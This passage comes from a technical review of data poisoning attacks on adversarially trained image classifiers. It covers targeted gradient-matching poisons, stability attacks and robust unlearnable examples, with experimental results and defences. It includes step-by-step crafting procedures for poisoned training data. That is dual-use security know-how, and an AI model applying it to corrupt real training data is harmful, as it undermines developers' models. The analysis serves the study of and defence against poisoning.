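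The paper also claims that the first kind of success is possible only if the poison budget is larger than the training budget, while the second is possible with any poison budget above zero. The first part of this claim resembles the containment argument, but that argument constrains only the average loss on the clean versions of the training images, so it doesn't establish anything definite about one test photograph outside that set. A small poison might be enough to cause an error on a photograph that adversarially trained models classify correctly in some runs and wrongly in others.

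The second half of the claim is plausible but weak, because adversarially trained models already misclassify many altered inputs without any poison, though not always with the label an attacker wants. The experiments test neither half, because their poison budgets (4/255 to 16/255) all exceed the training budget (2/255). Testing the claim would require a poison budget below the training budget and many targets, including some that are hard for the model.

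### What the attack achieved

For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues chose ten targets, each paired with a wrong label, and crafted the poison on a ResNet-18. They then adversarially trained five new models on each poisoned dataset, four ResNet-18s and one VGG-11, an older architecture. Each ResNet-18 rate below therefore comes from 40 runs, and each VGG-11 rate from only ten. They poisoned 4% of the images in CIFAR-10 and 0.5% in Tiny ImageNet, with a poison budget of 16/255.

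| Attack and target | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 victim | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 victim | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 victim | Tiny ImageNet, VGG-11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, untouched target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| Adapted attack, untouched target | 62.5% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 0.0% |
| Original attack, altered target | 2.5% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Adapted attack, altered target | 62.5% | 10.0% | 97.5% | 80.0% |

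On CIFAR-10, an attack that almost never works succeeds more than half the time once it is adapted to the defence, provided the architectures match. Natural and robust accuracy throughout training were almost the same with and without the poison, so even a developer who attacks the model during validation would probably miss the poisoning.

The attack still needs far more poison than gradient matching does against standard training. On CIFAR-10, it mostly failed with less than 4% of the data poisoned or with a poison budget well below 16/255. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Tiny ImageNet is easier to poison because it has more classes, and they note that they poisoned a smaller share of it. Some of the difference could also be explained by how much of a class the attacker controlled, since all the poisoned images come from a single class. Poisoning 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet covers all 500 training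 images in a class, while poisoning 4% of CIFAR-10 covers 2,000 of the 5,000 images in a class, or 40%.

The attack didn't change the label of any untouched target on VGG-11. Its 80% success rate for altered targets on Tiny ImageNet is hard to interpret without knowing how often a model trained on clean data would make the same mistakes. The original attack reaches 50% in the same setting, which suggests some of these targets may have been fragile even without poisoning.

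Transfer to VGG-11 is also weak under standard training. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues' attack succeeded 8% of the time on VGG-11 and 45% on ResNet-18, with a poison budget of 8/255. Crafting the poison on six models of three architectures, including VGG-11, raised the VGG-11 figure to 35%. The same approach might work against adversarial training, though the attacker would have to train several models adversarially.

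The attack could probably also be strengthened by cropping and flipping images while crafting the poison. Zhang and colleagues didn't do this, although their victim models were trained with both. Under standard training, this mismatch cut the original attack's success rate from about 91% to 32.5%. The 62.5% figure is therefore more likely to understate than overstate what a careful attacker could do to these ten targets.

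An attacker also has to guess the defence correctly. Against standard training on CIFAR-10, the adapted poison worked 40.0% of the time and the original poison 95.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the adapted noise having visible structure related to the pictures, while the original noise looks random, as one would expect if the two kinds of training rely on different features. Guessing the exact variety of adversarial training seems less important. The adapted poison changed the model's label for the untouched target in 56.7% of runs both with a variety that trains on milder adversarial examples and with one that finds them in a single large step.

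### Training for too long

Robust overfitting makes the poison more effective. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images in a CIFAR-10 training set to make models classify one unmodified image of a frog as a bird. They trained eight models on this dataset for 40 epochs (passes through the data), eight for 60 and eight for 80. The attack failed on all eight models at 40 epochs, succeeded on five at 60, and succeeded on all eight at 80. Robust accuracy on test data peaked and then fell in the 60- and 80-epoch runs, but not in the 40-epoch runs.

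A likely reason is that an overfitting model starts to memorize individual training images, including the details the attacker added. In Granziol's backdoor experiment, a defence similarly seemed to work until training went on for longer. But Zhang and colleagues' longer runs also gave the model more updates on the poison, so their experiment doesn't show whether overfitting itself made the attack succeed. They tested only one target and don't report how often models trained for 80 epochs on clean data would classify this frog as a bird.

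The natural defense is early stopping, which keeps the version of the model with the best robust accuracy on held-back data. Zhang and colleagues recommend it when they discuss overfitting in a separate attack, which puts small visible stickers on training images to lower overall accuracy. Developers should use it anyway, since robust overfitting harms models even without poisoned data. But it wouldn't completely stop the targeted attack. The models in the main experiment trained for only 40 epochs, partly to avoid robust overfitting, and the attack still succeeded in 62.5% of runs with 4% of the data poisoned.

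### Some targets are much easier than others

An average success rate over ten targets doesn't show how much success varies between them. A rate of 62.5% could mean that the attack works about six times in ten on every target, or that it almost always works on six and almost never on the other four. The difference matters to someone concerned with one particular input. If the attack always succeeds on some targets and always fails on the rest, the average also has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and training more models per target doesn't reduce it.

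Under standard training, attack success varies widely between targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, once for each of the nine wrong labels, with 1% of the data poisoned. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack worked in all eight training runs for 58.67% of the 900 cases, and in fewer than 40% of runs for 17.44% of cases.

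They then looked for a way to predict which targets are hard to poison without running an attack. They trained 100 models on clean data and recorded how often the models classified each test photograph correctly, across all epochs of all runs. A photograph that models classify correctly early and consistently should be hard to poison. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 planes classified correctly most often, compared with 93.83% on the 50 classified correctly least often.

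More poison only partly offsets the difficulty of a hard target. In a test on the ten hardest and ten easiest CIFAR-10 photographs by this score, poisoning 5% of the data worked 72.5% of the time on the hard ones, while poisoning only 0.1% worked 70.0% of the time on the easy ones.

Some of the easy targets may hardly need poisoning. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of a photograph and a wrong label, a model trained on clean data already gave that wrong label. Xu and colleagues removed these combinations when they compared wrong labels with one another. If the comparison between easy and hard planes includes them, some of the mistakes attributed to the poison would have happened without it.

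The score also predicts the attack's success better at the extremes than in between. Among 200 randomly chosen images of planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144. On Tiny ImageNet it didn't work consistently, and for one wrong label the photographs with the lowest scores were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues think 500 images per class are too few for the model's behaviour during training to be informative.

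Some targets are also much easier to attack than others in far simpler models. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu S and colleagues (2025) count how many training labels an attacker would have to change before some linear classifier could give a chosen input the wrong label. For one handwritten 0, changing two labels out of thousands was enough to get it classified as a 4.

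Nobody seems to have measured these differences under adversarial training, and they make Zhang and colleagues' results harder to generalize. Zhang and colleagues used the same ten CIFAR-10 targets that Geiping and colleagues used in *Witches' Brew*. This makes the two attacks easy to compare, but Geiping and colleagues had advised later researchers to draw new targets, ideally more of them, to avoid tuning attacks to a particular set. A more informative test would report each target separately, along with how often models trained on clean data already make the mistake. That comparison matters more with adversarial training because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. At a training budget of 8/255, a typical CIFAR-10 model misclassifies more than a tenth of ordinary test images without any poisoning.

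### The usual training budget

All the targeted attacks that Zhang and colleagues report use a training budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. Their successful CIFAR-10 attack used a poison budget of 16/255, eight times the training budget. Keeping that ratio at a training budget of 8/255 would require a poison budget of 64/255, a quarter of the full range of each colour value, which a person would easily notice. With a more realistic poison budget of 16/255, the ratio would be only two, and the CIFAR-10 attack mostly failed at that ratio (4/255 against 2/255). The ratio may not be the right guide, since 16/255 gives an attacker more room in absolute terms than 4/255. Still, these results give little reason to expect the attack to work as well at the usual training budget.

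The 2021 paper by Geiping and colleagues has some direct evidence at 8/255, but for a different attack, Bullseye Polytope. This attack alters training images so that the model's internal representations of them surround its representation of the target. The researchers tested it by retraining only a model's last layer on the poisoned data, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a poison budget of 16/255. The attack succeeded in all 20 trials without a defence, and in one of 20 with adversarial training at either 8/255 or 16/255. Adversarial training lowered natural accuracy from 92.0% to 77.8% at 8/255 and to 59.0% at 16/255.

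It's hard to carry this over to gradient matching, because retraining one layer is very different from training a whole network. *Witches' Brew* reports that Bullseye Polytope's objective worked in under 4% of runs on ResNet-18s trained from scratch with no defence. The adapted attack of Zhang and colleagues still needs to be tested against models trained from scratch at 8/255.

A developer who worries mainly about targeted poison has options that lose less accuracy than adversarial training. Geiping and colleagues propose simulating the attack during training. In each batch, they treat some images as stand-in targets, run a few steps of gradient matching on the others, and train on all of them with their correct labels. This cut the success of gradient matching from 90% to 0% in 20 trials, even though the attacker had retrained the model used to craft the poison with the same defence. Natural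 accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, and training took over four hours instead of 16 minutes. The method doesn't replace adversarial training where attackers can also alter test inputs.

Another option is to remove the poison. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) finds that effective poisons come to have gradients unlike those of other training examples, and proposes dropping such isolated examples during training. This may work less well against the adapted attack, which poisons 40% or all of a class, because that many poisoned images could have gradients similar to one another.

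## How can small changes to the training data remove robustness but keep accuracy?

An attacker can also try to lower robust accuracy over all inputs. The containment argument doesn't rule this out, because it only limits the loss on unaltered images. In the toy model from *Better Safe Than Sorry*, adversarial training fully restores natural accuracy after a poisoner has strengthened the weak features. But the recovered classifier relies heavily on those features, and a test-time attacker with a budget of 0.02 can move each feature's average from 0.01 to −0.01. Under that attack, the recovered classifier is right about 49% of the time, while a classifier that used only the robust feature would be right about 84% of the time.

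Tao, Feng and colleagues later used this weakness to build a stability attack on real networks (*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, 2022). Zhao and colleagues now list attacks on robustness as a separate class, alongside attacks on accuracy and fairness.

### How the attack works

For a stability attack, the attacker's goal G in the nested poisoning problem is the average loss under attack:

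$$G(\theta^*) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon_{\text{test}}} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ* denotes the parameters that adversarial training produces from the poisoned data. Without the inner maximum, this would be an ordinary attack on natural accuracy. Stability attacks are only useful against adversarial training, because a standard CIFAR-10 model trained on clean data already has 0% accuracy against twenty-step PGD and so has no robustness to remove.

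Tao and colleagues use a shortcut to avoid solving the problem exactly:

1. Train a crafting model on clean images for 10 epochs, using adversarial training with a budget of only 2/255.
2. Freeze it. For each training image, run 100 steps of PGD that lower the loss on the correct label, keeping the total change within a poison budget of 8/255.
3. Release the altered images with their correct labels.

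The second step solves

$$\min_{\|p_i\| \le \epsilon_{\text{poison}}} L(\theta_{\text{craft}},\, x_i + p_i,\, y_i),$$

so the poison is a kind of error-minimizing noise. The paper calls it a hypocritical perturbation, because it makes unreliable features look helpful. Unlike the crafting model of Huang and colleagues, this one is slightly robust and never sees the noise.

The crafting model's slight robustness probably matters because it affects which features the poison strengthens. A standard model relies partly on features that a tiny change can reverse. If the poisoner strengthens such a feature by 8/255, adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 can still cancel nearly all of it. A model trained with a budget of 2/255 relies on features that withstand changes of 2/255 but often not 8/255. With the poison added, these features can survive adversarial training, so the victim learns them.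 Test images contain them only at their original strength, so an attacker can reverse them. A crafting model trained at the full 8/255 would be less useful, since its features already withstand the test-time attack and learning them does little harm. Tao and colleagues tried crafting budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255, and 2/255 did the most damage.

Fowl and colleagues had also tried adversarially trained crafting models, with little success. They used error-maximizing noise, which pushes features away from the correct label instead of towards it. Tao and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction of the push, and they prove in a simple model that this direction can determine whether the attack works.

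### One strong feature and many weak ones

The model has two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and d + 1 features:

$$x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2), \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, \sigma^2).$$

𝒩(m, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The first feature is strong and the other d are weak, because η is much smaller than 1. In the worked example, σ = 1/3, η = 0.05, d = 1,200, and the poison, training and test budgets are all 0.1.

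A linear classifier gives feature i a weight wᵢ and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. Write μᵢ for the average of feature i in the direction of the correct label. An attacker who can move every feature by up to τ does best by moving each one by the full τ against its weight. The classifier is then right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \mu_i - \tau \sum_i |w_i|}{\sigma \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}\right),$$

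where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Adversarial training with budget τ looks for the weights that make this fraction largest. A feature can only help if its average is further than τ from zero, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the best weights are proportional to whatever is left after subtracting τ:

$$w_i \propto \mathrm{sgn}(\mu_i)\,\max\left(|\mu_i| - \tau,\ 0\right).$$

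On clean data with τ = 0.1, the strong feature gets a weight of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The weak features average 0.05, which is below τ, so they get no weight. The resulting classifier is robust and uses only the strong feature.

Suppose the poisoner pushes every feature away from the correct label by 0.1. The strong feature's average falls to 0.9 and each weak one's to −0.05. Subtracting the training budget, also 0.1, leaves 0.8 for the strong feature and nothing for the weak ones, so the classifier is the same as before. Tao and colleagues prove that the classifier stays the same whenever the training and poison budgets are equal, at least η/2, and less than 1/2.

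If the poisoner pushes every feature towards the correct label instead, the averages rise to 1.1 and 0.15. Error-minimizing noise does this here when the crafting model is the best standard classifier. Subtracting 0.1 now leaves the original clean averages, 1 and 0.05. Standard training on clean data would give the same weights, so the poison has completely cancelled the effect of adversarial training.

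| Training data | Weight on the strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0 | 99.87% | 99.65% |
| Pushed away from the label | 0.8 | 0 | 99.87% | 99.65% |
| Pushed towards the label | 1 | 0.05 | Almost 100% | 0.08% |

The accuracies in the last row follow from the weighted sum. On clean test data, the sum averages 1 + 1,200 × 0.05² = 4 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of (1/3) × √4 = 2/3. The average is six standard deviations above zero, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake. A test-time attacker with a budget of 0.1 lowers the strong feature's average to 0.9 and each weak feature's to −0.05. The sum then averages 0.9 − 1,200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = −2.1, which is 3.15 standard deviations below zero. The bound in the paper ignores the attack on the strong feature, so its upper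 limit on robust accuracy is slightly higher, at 0.13%.

The weak features are useful on ordinary inputs because 1,200 of them together are more informative than one strong feature. But a test-time attacker can reverse them all at once, so that they point to the wrong label.

In this model, the poison budget can be smaller than the training budget. With a poison budget of 0.06 and a training budget of 0.1, the weak features average 0.11 in the training data and keep a weight of 0.01 each, which cuts robust accuracy to about 78%.

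Testing on poisoned data would hide the damage. Suppose the developer sets aside some of the poisoned examples and attacks the classifier on them with a test budget of 0.1. The attack only returns the averages to 1 and 0.05, and the classifier is still right almost 100% of the time. The developer therefore needs test data that the poisoner has not altered.

### What happens on images

Real images don't divide into one strong feature and 1,200 equal weak ones, so the attack needed a test on real networks. Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with all three budgets at 8/255, and compared their poison with four earlier ones designed to lower natural accuracy. The figures are averages over three runs:

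| Poison | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, twenty-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.17% | 50.63% | 46.99% |
| Noise from a generator network | 81.25% | 48.25% | 44.79% |
| Unlearnable examples (Huang and colleagues) | 83.67% | 50.74% | 47.25% |
| Noise from a mathematical model of very wide networks | 82.99% | 49.17% | 45.36% |
| Error-maximizing noise (Fowl and colleagues) | 77.35% | 49.95% | 46.13% |
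| Stability attack | 88.07% | 37.61% | 35.44% |

The earlier poisons hardly affect robust accuracy, but the stability attack reduces it by about a quarter, and natural accuracy rises by almost six points. Robust overfitting probably doesn't explain the drop in robust accuracy, because all the models were trained with early stopping.

The damage is much smaller than in the Gaussian model, where robust accuracy drops from nearly 100% to nearly zero. The poisoned model is still far more robust than a standard one. One likely reason is that features in real images range widely in strength, and the poison pushes only some of them across the threshold that determines whether adversarial training keeps a feature.

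The attack had a similar effect on three other datasets: photographs of house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset | Natural accuracy, clean data | Natural accuracy, poisoned data | AutoAttack, clean data | AutoAttack, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.95% | 96.06% | 50.50% | 35.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% | 62.22% | 24.30% | 18.74% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.34% | 55.92% | 18.54% | 12.53% |

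In each case, robust accuracy falls by 23% to 32% of its original value. Tao and colleagues also made error-maximizing noise with the same crafting model. This noise lowered robust accuracy by less than two points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but from 50.50% to 42.48% on SVHN. Pushing features away from the label is therefore less harmful than pushing them towards it, but it still does some harm, whereas in the Gaussian model it does none.

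The poison also works on architectures other than the one it was crafted on. Noise crafted on a ResNet-18 lowered robust accuracy against twenty-step PGD by 12 to 14 points on five other networks (VGG-16, GoogLeNet, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and WideResNet-28-10). Natural accuracy rose on all five, including by ten points on VGG-16. The targeted attack of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, mostly failed when the victim had a different architecture. A stability attack only has to strengthen patterns that most networks would learn anyway, while a targeted attack has to steer the parameters towards one particular mistake.

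Tao and colleagues tested whether the poisoned model relies more on non-robust features by repeating the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with faint patterns taken from adversarially trained models. A new model trained on the relabelled images scored 27.46% on ordinary test images when the patterns came from a model trained on clean data, and 56.77% when they came from the poisoned model. Ilyas and colleagues got 63.3% with patterns from a standard model. The poisoned model's weaknesses thus seem closer to those of a standard model than those of a robust one.

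In the supplement to *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao and colleagues describe a somewhat stronger version of the poison that averages over random crops and flips while computing the noise. It lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.79%, with natural accuracy at 87.60%. The noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, which was designed to lower natural accuracy under adversarial training, had almost the same effect at these equal budgets, with 33.09% robust accuracy and 85.63% natural accuracy. The 0.3-point difference in robust accuracy is about the size of the variation between runs, although Tao and colleagues describe their attack as reliably more effective. Their method was much faster, taking 36 minutes to poison CIFAR-10, compared with more than 22 hours for the other.

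### How a developer might notice

A developer can detect the fall in robust accuracy by attacking the finished model on clean test images, but only if they know what accuracy to expect. On a familiar benchmark, 35% robust accuracy under AutoAttack would look suspicious. With a new dataset, nobody knows how robust a model trained on clean data would have been, and robust accuracy varies a great deal between datasets even without poison.

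Comparing a model's robustness on its training data and on held-back data from the same source can also be misleading. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024), which studies generalization bounds, applied this attack to CIFAR-100 with several poison budgets. Larger budgets lowered robust accuracy and narrowed the gap between the model's robust performance on its training data and on new data poisoned in the same way. The model had learned the poison, which is present in both sets, so the narrow gap was not the sign of general learning that it normally is.

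Standard training offers a warning sign that takes less compute to check. When Tao and colleagues used standard training on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the model's natural accuracy was 75.92%, compared with 94.23% after training on clean images. Adversarial training on the poisoned images gave a natural accuracy of 88.07%. Adversarial training almost never beats standard training on this measure when the data is clean. A developer could therefore train one model each way and compare them, though an attacker who expected this check might design the poison to pass it.

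### Larger training budgets

A developer can also use a larger perturbation budget in adversarial training. In the Gaussian model, the weak features average 0.15 after poisoning, so a training budget of 0.15 is just enough to remove them. In general, the budget needed is the poison budget plus η. Tao and colleagues prove that any smaller budget leaves some weight on every weak feature. In the worked example, robust accuracy rises steeply as the training budget approaches 0.15, from 0.08% at 0.10 to about 3% at 0.12, about 78% at 0.14 and 99.65% at 0.15.

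On real data, nobody knows η. Tao and colleagues therefore also give a bound that holds for any data and any poison within its budget. It extends the containment argument from natural loss to robust loss:

1. At test time, an attacker can turn a clean image x into x + δ, where δ is within the test budget.
2. The poisoner has replaced x with x + p in the training data, where p is within the poison budget. The attacked image x + δ is the same as (x + p) + (δ − p).
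3. The change δ − p is no larger than the test budget and the poison budget added together.
4. If the training budget is at least that large, the search around the poisoned image covers every image the attacker could reach from the clean one. The worst loss it finds is at least as high as the worst the attacker could cause.

Averaged over the training images, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon_{\text{test}}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon_{\text{poison}} + \epsilon_{\text{test}}} L(\theta, x+p+\delta, y)\right].$$

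When the poison and test budgets are equal, the training budget has to be twice as large as either. For example, if the poisoner raises a colour value from 120 to 128, a training budget of 16 covers everything from 112 to 144. That includes every value from 112 to 128, which is the range an attacker with a test budget of 8 could reach from the original.

Tao and colleagues say that the doubled budget is enough to ensure robustness, but the inequality has the same limits as the containment argument. Training has to make the right side small, which is difficult at a budget of 16/255, and the model still has to generalize to new images.

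Tao and colleagues tried training budgets between 8/255 and 16/255 on the poisoned CIFAR-10 data. In practice, a budget somewhat below 16/255 worked best. They also tried TRADES and MART, two variants of adversarial training with different losses.

| Training data and method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, budget 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Poisoned, budget 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
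| Poisoned, budget 8/255, blurred images | 83.95% | 40.07% |
| Poisoned, budget 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |
| Poisoned, TRADES, budget 12/255 | 79.63% | 47.83% |
| Poisoned, MART, budget 14/255 | 77.29% | 47.67% |

A training budget of 14/255 fully restores robust accuracy but removes the extra natural accuracy that the poison provided. Blurring recovers less than half of the lost robust accuracy. Adding random noise, cutting patches out of the images, and applying an automatically chosen mix of image changes each make a difference of about two points at most.

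### What a larger budget costs

In these results, the defence sacrifices little accuracy. Natural accuracy is about two points lower than with clean data at the usual budget, and robust accuracy is no lower. But this holds only if the data contains this poison.

In the Gaussian model, the poison adds 0.1 to every average, and raising the training budget by 0.1 subtracts it. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 on the poisoned data therefore gives exactly the same classifier as a budget of 0.1 on clean data. The match is only approximate on CIFAR-10, where a budget of 14/255 on the poisoned images gives about the same two scores as 8/255 on clean ones.

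Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, adversarially trained ResNet-18s on clean CIFAR-10 images and measured natural accuracies of 88.31% with a budget of 2/255, 86.41% with 4/255, 80.59% with 8/255 and 60.15% with 16/255. The poisoned model's 88.07% lies between the first two figures. The poison therefore seems to have affected natural accuracy much as cutting the training budget from 8/255 to between 2/255 and 4/255 would, though the match is only approximate because the two papers used different training settings.

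If the data is clean, a developer who doubles the training budget to 16/255 as a precaution loses about 20 points of natural accuracy. Other kinds of poison don't necessarily offset that loss. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) tested various training budgets on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimizing noise at a poison budget of 8/255, without random crops or flips. Natural accuracy was highest, at 76.53%, with a training budget of 6/255, and fell to 72.13% at 8/255, 67.23% at 12/255 and 61.70% at 16/255.

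So a developer has to know something about the poison before choosing a training budget. Tao and colleagues note that finding a good budget is slow, because each candidate requires another run of adversarial training, and that very large budgets may need much more data. The search also depends on clean test images. In the Gaussian example, a developer who compared training budgets by robust accuracy on poisoned examples, with a test budget of 0.1, would prefer 0.10 to 0.15, because the fragile classifier scores higher on that test.

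### When some of the data is clean

In all the experiments so far, the poisoner altered every training image. Tao and colleagues also mixed clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images in different proportions, keeping the training budget at 8/255. For comparison, they trained other models on the clean part alone. These are robust accuracies against twenty-step PGD, with natural accuracies in brackets:

| Clean share of the data | Trained on the clean part only | Trained on clean and poisoned images |
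|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 37.61% (88.07%) |
| 10% | 30.65% (63.90%) | 41.51% (87.49%) |
| 20% | 37.99% (70.99%) | 43.66% (88.30%) |
| 40% | 44.95% (77.11%) | 46.98% (86.46%) |
| 60% | 47.17% (80.33%) | 49.20% (85.29%) |
| 80% | 49.78% (81.60%) | 50.56% (82.72%) |
| 100% | 50.63% (82.17%) | – |

Whether the attack counts as a success depends on the baseline. Compared with training on a fully clean dataset, it lowers robust accuracy by about nine points when 90% of the images are poisoned, by less than four when 60% are, and by almost nothing when 20% are. Tao and colleagues emphasize this comparison, pointing out that robustness often falls below what the full clean dataset would give.

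Under a stricter test from Fowl and colleagues, a poison is effective only if adding the poisoned images is hardly better than leaving them out. The attack clearly fails this test when little of the data is clean. With 10% clean images, adding the poisoned ones raised robust accuracy from 30.65% to 41.51%. Adding them helped at every other proportion too, though by less than a percentage point when 80% of the data was clean. A developer who found the poison but could not undo it would therefore do better to keep the poisoned images than to discard them. Even training on the fully poisoned dataset gave about as much robustness as training on 10,000 clean images, a fifth of the full set.

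This is quite different from unlearnable examples under standard training, where poisoned images add almost nothing to what a model learns from the clean ones. Liu and colleagues explain that case with gradients. In their measurements, the average gradients from clean and poisoned images are nearly at right angles, so a training step on the poisoned images neither raises nor lowers the loss on clean ones. If α is the poisoned share and s the size of the training step, one step changes the clean loss L_c by about

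$$-s\,(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla_\theta L_c\|^2,$$

which depends only on the clean images. In a stability attack, the poisoned images still teach the model a good deal. They contain all the usual robust features, and adversarial training learns those along with the weaker features that the poison has strengthened.

The theorem about the Gaussian model depends even more on full control of the training data. If a tenth of the training examples in the worked example were clean, an adversarially trained classifier that relied on the weak features would get nearly all of those clean examples wrong, and these errors would outweigh its tiny improvement on the poisoned ones. The best linear classifier therefore gives the weak features almost no weight, and its robust accuracy is about 99.3%. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the same share of clean data recovered only about four of the thirteen lost points,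 so the Gaussian model explains the direction of the effect well but predicts its size poorly.

### Who could alter everything?

Tao and colleagues defend assuming full control by giving the example of an organization that releases internal data for peer assessment but doesn't want competitors to build robust models from it. The organization can alter every image before publication. A dishonest data vendor could do the same. Assuming full control also allows a worst-case analysis, which is useful for studying what adversarial training can guarantee.

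The assumption is unrealistic for outside attackers. An attacker who bought the expired web domains that Carlini and colleagues priced would have controlled less than 1% of the images in any dataset they studied. In the mixed-data experiment, poisoning 20% of the images lowered robust accuracy by 0.07 points, which is too small to tell from chance. The attack in its present form would probably have no measurable effect against a large dataset gathered from many sources.

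Attacks on natural accuracy have long had the same limitation. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) still finds that existing methods offer less protection when only part of the data is altered. In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Yu and Sakuma (2024) attribute this to training on the clean part of the data, which lowers the loss on clean test images when the attacker wants to raise it. Their attack targets the model's parameters instead of raising the loss directly. They train a deliberately bad "destination" model on wrong labels, then choose the noise so that a model trained on the mix of clean and poisoned data ends up with similar parameters. This lowered natural accuracy by more than 30% with only part of the data poisoned.

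A stability attack could use the same idea to steer training towards an accurate but fragile model, such as one produced by standard training. This would probably be harder, because the attacker would have to simulate adversarial training while computing the noise, and the victim's own adversarial training on the clean images would keep making the model more robust. Tao and colleagues leave attacks with partial control to future work.

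## Which changes to the data also destroy accuracy under adversarial training?

A stability attack leaves a model that does well on ordinary images, often better than a model trained on clean data. Other attackers want adversarial training to fail on ordinary images too. The containment argument limits them when the training budget is at least as large as the poison budget. An attacker can avoid this limit by using a larger poison budget or a kind of change that the training budget doesn't measure. Some poisons do damage even at equal budgets because they keep the model from doing well on the poisoned images themselves, so the argument guarantees little.

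### Noise made to survive adversarial training

Ordinary error-minimizing noise lowers the loss on an image, but the PGD search inside adversarial training raises it again. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu and colleagues put that search into the crafting of the noise:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|p_i\| \le \epsilon_{\text{poison}}}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon_{\text{craft}}} L(\theta,\, x_i+p_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

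The noise p now has to keep the loss low even after the worst change δ within a crafting budget, which is the attacker's guess at the victim's training budget. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, the procedure is:

1. Make five randomly cropped and flipped copies of each noisy image, and run ten steps of PGD on each copy to find its worst-case version.
2. Average the gradients at those worst-case versions, and move the noise one step in the direction that lowers the loss.
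3. Repeat both steps ten times, then update the crafting model on a worst-case version of the noisy images.

After 5,000 batches, the attacker freezes the crafting model and uses it to compute the final noise. Each batch takes about 560 gradient computations, compared with 11 for ordinary error-minimizing noise, so crafting took 22.6 hours instead of 0.4. The random crops and flips are essential. With a poison budget of 8/255 and a training budget of 4/255, the noise cut natural accuracy from 89.51% to 48.16%, but noise crafted without the crops and flips left it at 89.41%.

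The crafting budget has to be smaller than the poison budget. Otherwise the containment argument applies to the crafting itself, and no noise can make the image easier than it already was. Fu and colleagues got the most consistent results with a crafting budget of half the poison budget. These are natural accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 16/255 and a crafting budget of 8/255:

| Training budget | Clean data | Ordinary error-minimizing noise | Robust error-minimizing noise |
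|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 22.46% | 26.30% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 41.95% | 28.31% |
| 6/255 | 86.90% | 52.13% | 31.50% |
| 8/255 | 84.79% | 64.71% | 36.37% |

The noise loses its effect on natural accuracy as the training budget approaches the poison budget. When Zhang and colleagues set both budgets to 8/255, natural accuracy was 83.68%, about two points higher than with clean data, but the noise lowered robust accuracy by 12.55 points. Once the budgets are equal, adversarial training can cancel a cue that exists only in the noise. Weak features that real images also contain can still remain effective, which is why the noise then acts as a stability attack.

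Clean images also weaken the poison, by an amount that depends on the ratio of the poisoning budget to the training budget. Fu and colleagues poisoned 80% of CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. At a training budget of 2/255, the model reached 82.98% natural accuracy, slightly less than the 83.37% it reached when trained on the clean 20% alone, so adding the poisoned images didn't help. At 4/255, it reached 88.09%, compared with 79.41% when training on the clean images alone. The poison had halved accuracy when it covered the whole dataset, but here the poisoned images were nearly as useful for training as clean ones would have been.

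The architecture can matter as much. Noise crafted on a ResNet-18 cut the accuracy of four architectures to between 41% and 65% at a training budget of 4/255, but a DenseNet-121 reached 81.48%, less than two points below its accuracy when trained on clean data.

*Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) attributes the noise's robustness mostly to adversarially training the model used to craft it, and less to searching for worst-case changes while adjusting the noise. The paper therefore replaces that search with random changes, which saves time and makes the noise more stable.

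### Features of another class

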